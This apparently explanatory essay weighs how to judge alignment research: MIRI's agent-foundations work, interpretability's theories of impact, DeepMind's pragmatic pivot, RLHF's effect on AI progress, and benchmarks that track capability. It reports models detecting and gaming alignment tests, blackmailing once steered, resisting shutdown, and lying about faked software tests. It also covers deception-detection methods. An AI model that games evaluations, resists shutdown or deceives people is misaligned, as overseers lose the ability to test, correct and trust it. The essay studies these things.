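4. Without such a description, then, developers will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe. The right way to avoid this is to understand what they are doing, starting with the description.

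This case depends on the value of fundamental understanding as protection against problems nobody has thought of. Dewey remarked that it doesn't depend on any specific claim about how an AI might fail, or which HRAD problem would prevent which failure. That is a respectable reason for basic science, but the donor can't use it to work out what kind of system the theory has to fit.

Soares considered this a decent summary, with two corrections. He didn't think that an advanced AI had to be free of bugs. He expected that an AI with a seriously flawed design most likely wouldn't work, or would be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to deploy it. He worried about choices that look small early on and later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision made in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C, who marked the end of a piece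 of text with a special character instead of recording its length, which led to security holes that programmers are still dealing with.

He also said that MIRI worried less about unknown problems than Dewey suggested, and often had foreseeable kinds of failure in mind. A system might look for extreme solutions its designers never considered. Its goal might match theirs while it is weak but diverge as it becomes more capable. Or it might have an incentive to mislead its programmers. Dewey asked which HRAD topics addressed which failures. Soares answered that there usually wasn't a simple match, because a better understanding of reasoning should help with many failures at once. But he said MIRI would have chosen different problems if it had expected very different failures.

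This reply partly answers the objection, because it names failures. But someone could accept all three and still not know whether a theory of logical uncertainty would help with any of them. The donor can at least ask the lie detector researchers to show her a model that lies.

### From 25% to 10%

Dewey shared more of MIRI's outlook than his conclusion might suggest. He agreed that the existing theories of ideal agents were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried if they can't describe what an advanced AI is doing well enough to be confident that it is aligned. He doubted that HRAD would supply the description, and gave three estimates:

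| Question | Dewey's estimate |
|---|---|
| Will HRAD apply to early advanced AI systems? | About 25% |
| Would a mature theory significantly help developers align AI, if people did relatively little other alignment research? | About 20% |
| Would it significantly help, given the other research people are likely to do? | About 10% |

His main reason for the first figure was that he could find no case in which people had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. The closest existing thing to HRAD was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and nobody seemed to have applied it to a real system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he thought that supported a much weaker case. He also suspected that the theory would take too much computation to apply,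 and that less demanding approximations might lose the properties that made it attractive. Even if someone could describe a neural network as an approximation to ideal reasoning, the description might not help anyone see how the network works or where it will fail.

Soares thought AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred to cite Turing, Shannon and Bayes, whose theories help people build things. For example, machine-learning researchers can often use Bayesian reasoning to explain why a method works, and he hoped a good theory of logical uncertainty would be similarly useful.

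The second estimate is a little lower because few AI researchers had become strong advocates of HRAD. Here Dewey relied partly on the 2016 investigation. Open Philanthropy had asked four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics to review five recent results that MIRI had chosen, four of them on logical uncertainty. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy judged the total output to be roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

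The notable exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, the first one reviewed in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). They worked on getting a formal logical system to reason about itself, motivated by self-updating programs. The outside reviewer pointed out that they hadn't tried it on any such program, and that it could fail at scale in ways that are hard to predict. Soares agreed with this overview and said the follow-up project was going slowly.

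Before the reviews came in, MIRI predicted that the reviewers wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress. If that's right, the reviews are weak evidence about MIRI's progress, but they do suggest that a donor had few ways to assess it. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style and distance from academia explained the cool reception. He believed that something like this had happened with philosophers, who he thought had undervalued MIRI's work on decision theory. But AI researchers had taken up other topics MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility, so he didn't think they were simply ignoring the organisation.

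For the third estimate, Dewey compared HRAD with the alternatives, especially an approach he called learning to reason from humans. Developers would train a system to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve, so it could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. He was about 75% confident that other research of this sort was more promising than HRAD. One commenter worried that the alternative looked better only because it was newer and had received at most a tenth as much public discussion as MIRI's approach.

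The figure drops from 20% to 10% because HRAD becomes less valuable if something else works, not because of the quality of HRAD itself. Both figures assume that the research reaches maturity. If the donor thinks there is a one-in-five chance of that happening in time, her estimate falls to 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, before she considers how much difference her own money makes.

Dewey still wanted some of this work to continue. MIRI's researchers had thought about the problem for longer than almost anyone and disagreed with him, so he thought it would be a mistake to give their view only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth. Hardly anyone else would fund HRAD, and MIRI could use more money immediately. He wanted enough HRAD work done to find out whether it was more important than it seemed. MIRI was already about the right size for that purpose, so he was ambivalent about paying for it to expand.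 Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant had been a similar compromise. It gave MIRI $500,000, when closing much of MIRI's funding gap would have taken about $1.5 million a year for two years.

Dewey also said that attempts to apply complete axiomatic descriptions to existing AI systems would be most likely to change his mind. If advanced AI is going to resemble today's systems, a theory that will help with advanced AI should already help a little with today's systems.

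### One system, or every system?

MIRI's supporters and critics weren't always arguing about the same claim. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found four different justifications for HRAD in papers, forum posts and conversations with researchers:

| Justification | What HRAD would provide | Does it put HRAD first? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding of topics that matter for AI safety | No, it claims only some value |
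| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agents and reasoning, perhaps without a precise theory | Yes |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an AI system that people understand from the ground up | Yes |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI system will do | Yes |

The last three all include the claim that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without this kind of research. Incidental utility is much easier to defend. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that decision theory can help people understand how an AI with a flawed way of making decisions might fail, but he didn't compare this benefit with those of other research. The donor could agree with him completely and still fund the lie detector. If MIRI's supporters defend HRAD by its incidental benefits and then ask her to fund it ahead of everything else, they repeat Alice's mistake with Bob.

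MIRI's staff have mostly argued for deconfusion. They compare aligning AI today to sending a rocket to the Moon before anyone has invented calculus. Abram Demski of MIRI also expects people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, which precise specification requires. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who defended prediction, although some critics seem to have assumed this was the goal. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, does pursue prediction.

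Precise specification and prediction sound alike, but they differ in how much of the world the theory has to cover. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how the AI system x will act. For precise specification, researchers need a theory that makes P(x) true of at least one advanced system:

∃x P(x)

For prediction, they need a theory that makes it true of every system, including neural networks whose workings nobody understands:

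∀x P(x)

A theory that covers one particular system is far easier to achieve than one that covers every system, but it doesn't make anyone safe until developers build that system. If the system costs ten times as much as an ordinary neural network or arrives five years later, a company in a hurry will build the network instead, and the theory may not apply to it. A theory that covered every system would avoid this problem, but it may be impossible.

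One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought people were unlikely to develop a strongly principled understanding of how practical AI systems reason, and Soares, in his comments on the reviews, agreed that this was the default outcome. He traced most of the dispute to two other points. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be harder to align AI without such an understanding, and easier to change which kind of transformative AI comes first by doing basic research. So part of MIRI's answer was that its results might influence what kind of AI companies build.

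### Each step adds an assumption

Rohin Shah, who had criticised general arguments because they don't show how to fix the problem, made a related criticism of HRAD. HRAD might lead to safe AGI if researchers develop a theory of rational agents, use it to improve machine learning, and then use the improved machine learning to build the AGI. Each step in this argument adds an assumption, and the conclusion depends on all of them.

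How much this matters depends on how exact the theory is. People can build search engines on programming languages, and programming languages on logic gates, because each layer does almost exactly what the layer above requires. Theories of management may well help someone run a company better, but they are too inexact for anyone to build five more layers of theory on them. If each inference has an independent 80% chance of holding, a chain of two holds 64% of the time and a chain of four holds 41% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, the chain of four holds 96% of the time. Shah suspected, with low confidence, that MIRI's theories would always be of the less exact kind, and that AGI was at least two steps away from them.

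Researchers disagree about whether an exact theory of intelligence is possible. Richard Ngo contrasted momentum, which physicists define with a short equation, with evolutionary fitness, which biologists need but can't specify simply for a given animal. He suspected that intelligence was more like fitness. Demski largely agreed, but replied that this made little difference to the case for MIRI's work. He argued that if biologists didn't yet have the theory of evolution, they should want it, however messy fitness turned out to be. Shah answered that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that have taken them.

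## Can progress be measured? The case of interpretability

Researchers who test an antidepressant on animals can later find out whether it helps people. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because a failed test on a dangerous system could be catastrophic. They need earlier signs that their research is making progress.

The donor's three researchers could spend two years raising their detector's score on today's models and report progress to her every month. She needs to know why a good result would be evidence about later models, which may hide their lies better.

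Interpretability researchers have argued about this in public for years, and in 2025 one leading team announced that it had changed course.

### Nineteen reasons to look inside a model

Interpretability researchers usually call a theory of change a "theory of impact". In 2022 Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 of them in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which took him one to three hours to write. A small discussion group then scored each theory out of ten. The highest score went to the idea that interpretability would speed up other alignment research by letting people see why a model gives misaligned answers. Auditing a model for deception came second.

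The group disagreed about when to use the tools. Nanda wanted to audit finished models. A model gets no feedback in training on what its thoughts look like, so even one that deceives people skilfully may be unable to hide its deception from a tool that reads its activations. He wrote that if aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts without them noticing. Others preferred to use the tools during training, to steer it away from deceptive models before any became skilful, but Nanda suspected that the pressure of training would stop the tools from working.

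A list this long seems to make success likely. If each of the 19 theories had an independent 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be

1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 62%

Most theories of how interpretability could reduce AI risk depend on a tool that reliably shows what a large model is doing. If there is a 10% chance that anyone builds such a tool in time, the chance that at least one of these theories works is at most 10%, however many there are.

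Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, another safety researcher, went through the list in 2023 and rejected nearly all of it in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. His most common complaint was that people could get the same benefit more directly by other means:

| What interpretability might do | Segerie's reply |
|---|---|
| Speed up other alignment research | Only if some of the other theories are right |
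| Predict how future systems will behave | Researchers usually explain a surprising behaviour after someone has found it by other means |
| Detect deception | The tools are far too weak, and ordinary prompting would probably find it first |
| Persuade people to slow down | It might, but there are other ways to show that a model is deceptive |
| Support regulation and safety norms | Tests of what models can do are more direct, and people can already run them |

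Segerie gave the most space to deception. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model, meaning every concept it represents internally, and check the list for dangerous ones. He answered that a feature isn't dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. There may also be no deceptive plan to find. He quoted Evan Hubinger, who studies deceptive models, on a factory cleaning robot that has never considered what it would do in a jungle. Likewise, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may not have thought about doing so, and may still take the opportunity when it comes. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception. Segerie thought the field had reached level two.

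He was right that the tools are weak, but testing a model's behaviour has limits too. According to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, neither approach is likely to be highly reliable without a substantial breakthrough, because people can rarely be very confident about complex properties of complex systems in unpredictable situations. So the donor shouldn't expect her detector to be enough on its own, but she can ask whether it catches anything that behavioural tests miss.

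In a later review of his list, Nanda said he went back and forth on how much researchers should think about theories of impact day to day, rather than just trying to do good science. By 2025, when he was leading Google DeepMind's interpretability team, he favoured thinking about them more.

### From reverse-engineering to proxy tasks

His team had set out to reverse-engineer neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode (a human-readable outline of a program). Anyone who had such a specification for a language model could, in principle, look up when the model lies.

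Even small models have been hard to interpret. Segerie discussed a study of how GPT-2 small, an early language model, prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word of a sentence. The researchers needed an intricate diagram to explain that one choice, and they didn't explain why the model was considering those two names. Other researchers studied a model with only two layers and, after refining their explanation four times, could account for 86% of its performance on a simple task. In January 2026, the post *AlgZoo* presented models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that still had no interpretation.

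Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on a method called the sparse autoencoder. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many concepts, and reading neurons one by one tells researchers little. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the network's activations x as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction that researchers hope corresponds to one concept, and each f measures how strongly that concept is present. Training pushes most of the f's to zero. If the method worked perfectly, people could read any activation as a short list of concepts.

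The team tracked its progress by measuring how much information the rewriting lost for a given number of active entries. Better designs lost less, but nobody knew how small the loss had to be. A dictionary could account for 95% of the variation in a model's activations and still contain nothing about lying, if lying makes up only 1% of it. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team admitted that its first six months of this work had taught it little about whether the method would ever do what it wanted.

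They learned much more by giving the method jobs to do:

- They predicted that a classifier built from dictionary entries would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary one. By and large, it didn't.
- The method did similarly badly at making models forget particular knowledge.
- It did help people find things they hadn't thought to look for. For example, models turned out to have internal markers for whether they know any facts about a given person or thing.

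In the one counterexample, a study by another group, sparse autoencoders seemed better at spotting personal information, though not when the text was only in English. Nanda's team decided that the method was useful but didn't deserve the effort the field was putting into it, and gave it a lower priority. They doubted they could have reached this conclusion confidently by looking only at how much information the rewriting lost.

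The Google DeepMind team now recommends that every project have a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help AGI go well, and a proxy task for measuring progress towards it. A proxy task is good enough if success at it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the goal. The team also supports exploring out of curiosity, but says researchers should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that confirms what they think they've found. If they want to continue without one, they should extend the limit only once.

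The team also advises people to start with the methods that take the least effort. When they investigated why Gemini resisted shutdown, they needed only to read its written reasoning and reword its instructions. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same rewording.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, Nanda said that a few case studies had strongly influenced his thinking. The team regards trying to reverse-engineer whole networks as one bet among several and doesn't claim that anyone should stop, but it thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good with proxy tasks on modern models. It wants results within about ten years, and especially values work that would be useful if AGI arrives in two to five.

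### A model that recognised its tests

Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The tests therefore no longer worked as a proxy for how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

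Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic dealt with the problem by using a steering vector. To make one, researchers typically give a model two prompts that differ in one respect, in this case whether the situation looks like a test. They then subtract one set of activations from the other:

v = a(test) − a(real use)

While the model works, they subtract some multiple of v from its activations h:

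h′ = h − αv

Subtracting the vector should make the model behave more as it would if it thought the situation was real. After the subtraction, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in roughly 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although many people had worked on them partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts like this one.

This is good evidence against Segerie's view that people can usually do better without interpretability. The ordinary solution would have been to write more realistic tests, but Sonnet could detect when a language model had written the test material, which ruled out most of the easy ways to make such tests.

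The 8% is harder to interpret. The vector may contain something besides awareness of tests, so subtracting it might cause bad behaviour that Sonnet would never show in real use. The Google DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check. One check is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size. If Sonnet then misbehaved in 7% of cases, most of the 8% would probably come from interfering with the model at all. If the rate stayed at 0%, the original explanation would look much stronger.

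The example also only partly supports proxy tasks. Lindsey's team began by asking what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it resorted to blackmail more often. Google DeepMind reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. Several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail, so a team that aimed only to stop those remarks might have finished too early. Nanda's team attributes Lindsey's success partly to unusually good judgement and partly to early access to new models, and doubts that most researchers have these advantages.

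### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become a worse guide once people start optimising for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely favourable review of the DeepMind approach, identifies this as the risk present throughout the approach. The Google DeepMind team had already given the same warning, using a lie detector as its example.

Suppose that in 80% of the lies in a benchmark, the model first writes something like "I should lie now". A detector that looks only for such admissions will catch 80% of the lies and outscore one that catches 60% of lies of every kind, so a donor who went by the benchmark would fund the first detector. But if a later model no longer writes such admissions, that detector will catch nothing, while the second may still catch 60%.

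Researchers can often get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first words of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. This works remarkably well today, but a commenter under the DeepMind post expected, plausibly, that smarter models would be less susceptible to it. Researchers could test this now by training a model to know about the trick and then trying the trick on it. Another participant preferred to study real models where possible, because exploring an artificial one may reveal only its quirks, but accepted the idea as a narrow test of one expected change.

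For lie detection, the Google DeepMind team suggests using lies that models tell in ordinary work, for instance when asked whether they faked a software test. But someone first has to collect such cases and establish that they are lies rather than mistakes. The team thinks it would be reasonable not to study lie detection until people have found better examples. Anyone who asks the donor for two years' salary to build a detector should be able to answer this objection.

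Even when researchers score well, they may not understand the model. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that researchers who judge themselves by proxy tasks will learn to change a model's behaviour without learning how the model works. He wants them to choose: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." Lindsey's team did change Sonnet's behaviour with only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside it.

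An intervention can be valuable even if nobody knows why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But they were giving it to people similar to those who had already taken it. Researchers who steer Sonnet want a method that will work on a model nobody has built yet. To judge whether it will, they need at least some idea of why it worked on Sonnet.

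One response is to use proxy tasks that test understanding. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Nanda's team admires this work but points out that the investigators had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. A simpler test starts with an explanation of why a model deceives people. Researchers use it to predict that a small change to the prompt will stop the deception, and then make the change. If the model still deceives people, the explanation was wrong.

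### The case for full understanding

Not every problem has a proxy task. Future models may reason in strings of numbers instead of words, and the Google DeepMind team considers detecting deception in that kind of reasoning extremely important. But it knows too little about such models to study them productively yet, and recommends waiting. That makes sense if capabilities grow gradually. If they jump suddenly, a useful proxy may not arrive in time, so anyone who expects a jump has more reason to want a general understanding of how networks work.

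Richard Ngo argued for this kind of understanding in a 2023 reply to Segerie. He called interpretability the clear best bet for a more principled understanding of deep learning, and thought that was reason enough to pursue it. One example in the discussion that followed was a model that researchers trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Although nobody had shown it a board, the model developed an internal representation of one, and researchers found by altering this representation that the model used it to make predictions. Several mathematical theories of deep learning can't easily explain this.

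Christopher Potts of Stanford gives examples of interpretability's practical benefits in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus found a record-setting image classifier by using a new method of explaining a network's decisions. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a network that continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for some language models. Understanding how a network works can therefore bring benefits that researchers didn't plan. But the benefit in these two cases was better performance, which doesn't by itself show that interpretability makes models safer.

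Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* argues that nobody can stop AI progress, but people can change the order in which they build things. On that view, a full understanding of models is most valuable if it comes before dangerous systems do. There are few signs that this will happen soon. Nanda's team reports that sparse autoencoders still lose a significant amount of information and sees no sign that this will change. Networks also partly compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component did. The team suspects that a network's behaviour comes from some orderly structure that people can understand, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb on which researchers have made little progress. The team can't rule out that more time and money would solve these problems, and people have been too pessimistic before. Many thought vision models were impossible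 to understand, but researchers have since made real progress on them.

### Could Newton have stated a theory of change?

Ngo also commented on the DeepMind post, questioning the demand for a theory of change and arguing that it is nearly impossible to identify one in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented the theory, and considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. He had made the same point to Segerie about electricity and Galileo's astronomy. Ngo called this a provocative version of his claim. He worried that constant talk of impact steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind great discoveries, and that much of the field had given up on the most fundamental problems.

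If Ngo is right, the donor could reject the most valuable research of all because nobody can yet tell her what it is for.

The history partly supports him. Newton could hardly have foreseen what engineers would do with mechanics. But he had ways to tell whether he was getting it right. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as an apple on a tree. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should fall towards the Earth with 1/3,600 of the apple's acceleration:

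9.8 / 3,600 = 0.0027 m/s²

Anyone who knows the radius r of the Moon's orbit (about 384,000 km) and the time T it takes to go round (27.3 days) can calculate its actual acceleration:

4π²r / T² = 0.0027 m/s²

This agreement gave no hint of what mechanics would be good for, but it was excellent evidence of progress.

Galileo is a weaker example than he seems, because he had a practical justification for his telescope before he made the discoveries that made him famous. In 1609 he showed it to the rulers of Venice and explained that they could use it to spot enemy ships hours earlier. Darwin is a better example, at least against short deadlines. He worked on natural selection for about twenty years before he published it in 1859. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar that kept its nectar at the bottom of a tube almost 30 cm long, and predicted that there must be a moth with a tongue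 long enough to reach it. Entomologists described the moth in 1903, twenty-one years after his death, though he had plenty of other evidence to work with.

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered the DeepMind post with another historical case, the glassmakers of 17th-century Venice, whose craft was going through a transformation that reminded him of interpretability today. Stories like these can show that curiosity sometimes leads to useful results, but not how often, because people rarely tell the stories of programmes that failed. Newton, for example, was no less brilliant or curious during the decades he spent on alchemy, about which he wrote roughly a million words.

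Imagine 100 programmes of basic research, of which 5 lead to a breakthrough. Suppose that nobody in those 5 could have stated a theory of change at the start, and that the same is true of 85 of the 95 failures. If the donor picks at random from the 90 programmes without a theory of change, her chance of funding a breakthrough is

5 / 90 = 5.6%

Her chance would have been 5% if she had picked from all 100. She shouldn't refuse every programme that lacks a theory of change, because she would miss all five breakthroughs. But knowing that a programme lacks one barely helps her decide which to choose.

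Ngo's argument applies as well to Dewey's basic-science case for HRAD as it does to interpretability. Segerie objected in 2023 that the argument proves too much, and that people have to examine each research direction on its merits. Ngo then suggested looking for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where researchers can get rapid feedback from reality, and said interpretability had both.

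Ngo used similar reasons to compare interpretability with another basic research programme. One commenter preferred to work directly on mathematical theories of deep learning, such as the neural tangent kernel, a simplified account of how extremely wide networks learn. Ngo replied that such theories do little to connect networks with the real world, and compared them to the older statistical theory that had failed to predict deep learning's success. The commenter thought the kernel could provide the missing explanations, but that nobody had bothered to work them out. Newton's example has no bearing on this disagreement, which is about which theory explains more.

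Ngo and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind agree that researchers should often test their ideas against reality. The team accepts that its approach may sacrifice some breakthroughs. It thinks part of the field should follow its curiosity, but expects that too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. In June 2023, according to Segerie, 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, were about interpretability. Ngo agreed that junior researchers were probably doing too much of it.

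Rohin Shah replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He believed that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could avert a catastrophe, though people might not know beforehand that they were enough. Ngo wants science that would let people know beforehand. He puts the chance of doom below 50%, so he doesn't think everyone will die without such a science, but he thinks it would take luck for engineering alone to be enough. For the donor, this disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is and how certain she needs to be.

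### What to ask the researchers, and when

She can take Ngo's objection seriously without writing a blank cheque. People who do basic research may not be able to tell her how it will reduce the risk, but they can tell her what they expect to observe. She could ask for something like this:

| | The lie detector | Basic research into how models represent truth |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Which lies it should catch, how lies in later models might differ, and how well the simplest methods already do | What they can't yet explain, and what they expect to see if their idea is right |
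| After a year | How well it catches new kinds of lies, in a model that came out after they began | Which predictions they wrote down before they looked, and how many came true |
| On deciding to stop | Which result fell short of the level they had set, and what still works | Which prediction failed, and whether that counts against their method or the whole idea |

The opening statement needn't take long. In a session at a 2023 workshop, which its organiser wrote up as *Impact stories for model internals*, researchers thought through exactly what they were aiming for and why. Researchers who can't find a proxy task should explain why one is hard to find and why the work is worth doing anyway. A commenter on the DeepMind post proposed this exception, and the reply was that it seemed reasonable but set a high bar.

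After a year, the donor should ask someone else to choose the test, so that the researchers can't tune the detector to it. The test also has to be large enough. Suppose reading a model's reasoning catches 50 out of 100 lies and the detector catches 55 out of another 100. With samples this small, luck alone often produces a gap of about 7 percentage points, so the result doesn't show that the detector is better. With 1,000 lies in each sample, luck typically produces a gap of about 2 points, and a lead of 5 would be worth taking seriously. The detector's score may also have risen just because the new model is more capable, so reading the model's reasoning needs to be retested on the same model.

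Nanda's team could explain clearly why it turned away from sparse autoencoders because it had made a prediction that failed. Without a prediction, researchers can always say they need another year. The donor and her researchers could agree now that if, after twelve months, the detector does no better than reading the model's reasoning, they will stop and publish what they found, and she will keep the money for the second year's salaries.

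## Could the research make things worse?

If the detector fails its test after twelve months, the donor has lost the money she spent on salaries. A working detector could do more harm. Suppose an AI company uses it to train a sales assistant that no longer makes embarrassing false claims. Customers buy more of the product, investors take interest, and the company builds its next, more dangerous model six months sooner.

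Whether the detector does more good than harm depends on what people do with it, so she can't work that out from a general argument for AI risk. AI could be catastrophic whether the detector catches a deceptive system or mainly makes that system arrive earlier.

### Learning from human feedback

People have argued most about the harm done by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the work Alice pressed on Bob. In its standard form, a second model learns to predict people's ratings and then scores the main model's outputs during training. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017.

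In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that he had expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble, because people often can't tell whether an action will turn out well, and because a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 had no interest in these difficulties, because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study how it fails and build better methods on it, such as debate.

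He still thought this had been worthwhile, and that the harm was small. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in those years, though not among the top 10, and that it brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He argued that companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it unhelpful, because people would underestimate what the models could do and then rush to catch up. He compared this strategy to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

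ChatGPT had come out less than two months before the post. In the comments, one critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more credit to the free and convenient chat interface, and to large improvements in the underlying models that the public hadn't noticed.

Christiano and his critic disagreed less once they compared estimates. The critic estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks in total. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

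Neither Christiano nor the critic had good evidence about how much of this was due to RLHF. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 trained with RLHF and one trained without it. Christiano considered the difference modest, but OpenAI may have changed the training data too. The critic later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic chatbot of February 2023, which outsiders guessed had been trained without RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. A company could settle the question by randomly assigning customers a model with or without RLHF and comparing how much they use and pay for each.

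Another commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. He answered that doing things sooner matters, and that people have to compare any harm with the benefits. That is a fair reply, but the benefit then depends on what alignment researchers did with their head start. By his own account, they got less out of it than he had planned. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. He thought the most compelling argument against his impact was that people could have waited for RLHF and meanwhile worked on something that suited smaller models. If the benefit was smaller, a few weeks of acceleration might cancel it.

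Christiano wants each RLHF research project to address an important failure, for example by getting correct answers out of a model when the human judges can't check them. The donor could also ask whether a product team would build her detector within a year without her. If so, her grant probably adds little to either the benefit or the harm.

### Safety scores that rise by themselves

A safety researcher may be doing capabilities research without realising it if the score she is trying to improve mostly reflects how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how common such scores are. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

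They started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including maths, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled each test to have the same mean and spread, and put the results in a table B with a row for each model. They then found the weighting of the tests, PC₁, along which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is its weighted total:

Capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

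This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as this number did. They set up every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
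|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | It answers hard science questions (used in research on supervising superhuman systems) | 78% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers to another model's | 62% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −31% |
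| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so several of these safety benchmarks track capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. Companies can raise those scores just by training bigger models, so a researcher who works on them may be solving a problem that bigger models will soon solve anyway. The negative figures show that more capable models aren't safer in every respect.

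The study doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable. Taller schoolchildren tend to read better because they are older, but reading lessons don't make them taller. Similarly, a method might make a model more truthful without improving its maths. To find out, someone has to test one model's truthfulness and maths before and after applying the method. Ren and colleagues know about this check, but they doubt that people will keep doing it once a benchmark becomes popular.

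They prefer scores that separate the two things by design, and give calibration as an example. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she says the chance is 70%. One common measure, the Brier score, correlates about 96% with accuracy across language models, because it also depends on whether the answers are correct. Another, which measures only the gap between stated confidence and results, correlates 20%. A researcher can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the score.

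Ren and colleagues call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to safety research, because verbal arguments failed to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability. That seems too strong, because their results show only that people can't tell what a benchmark measures by argument alone. Arguments might still help people identify which failures would be disastrous.

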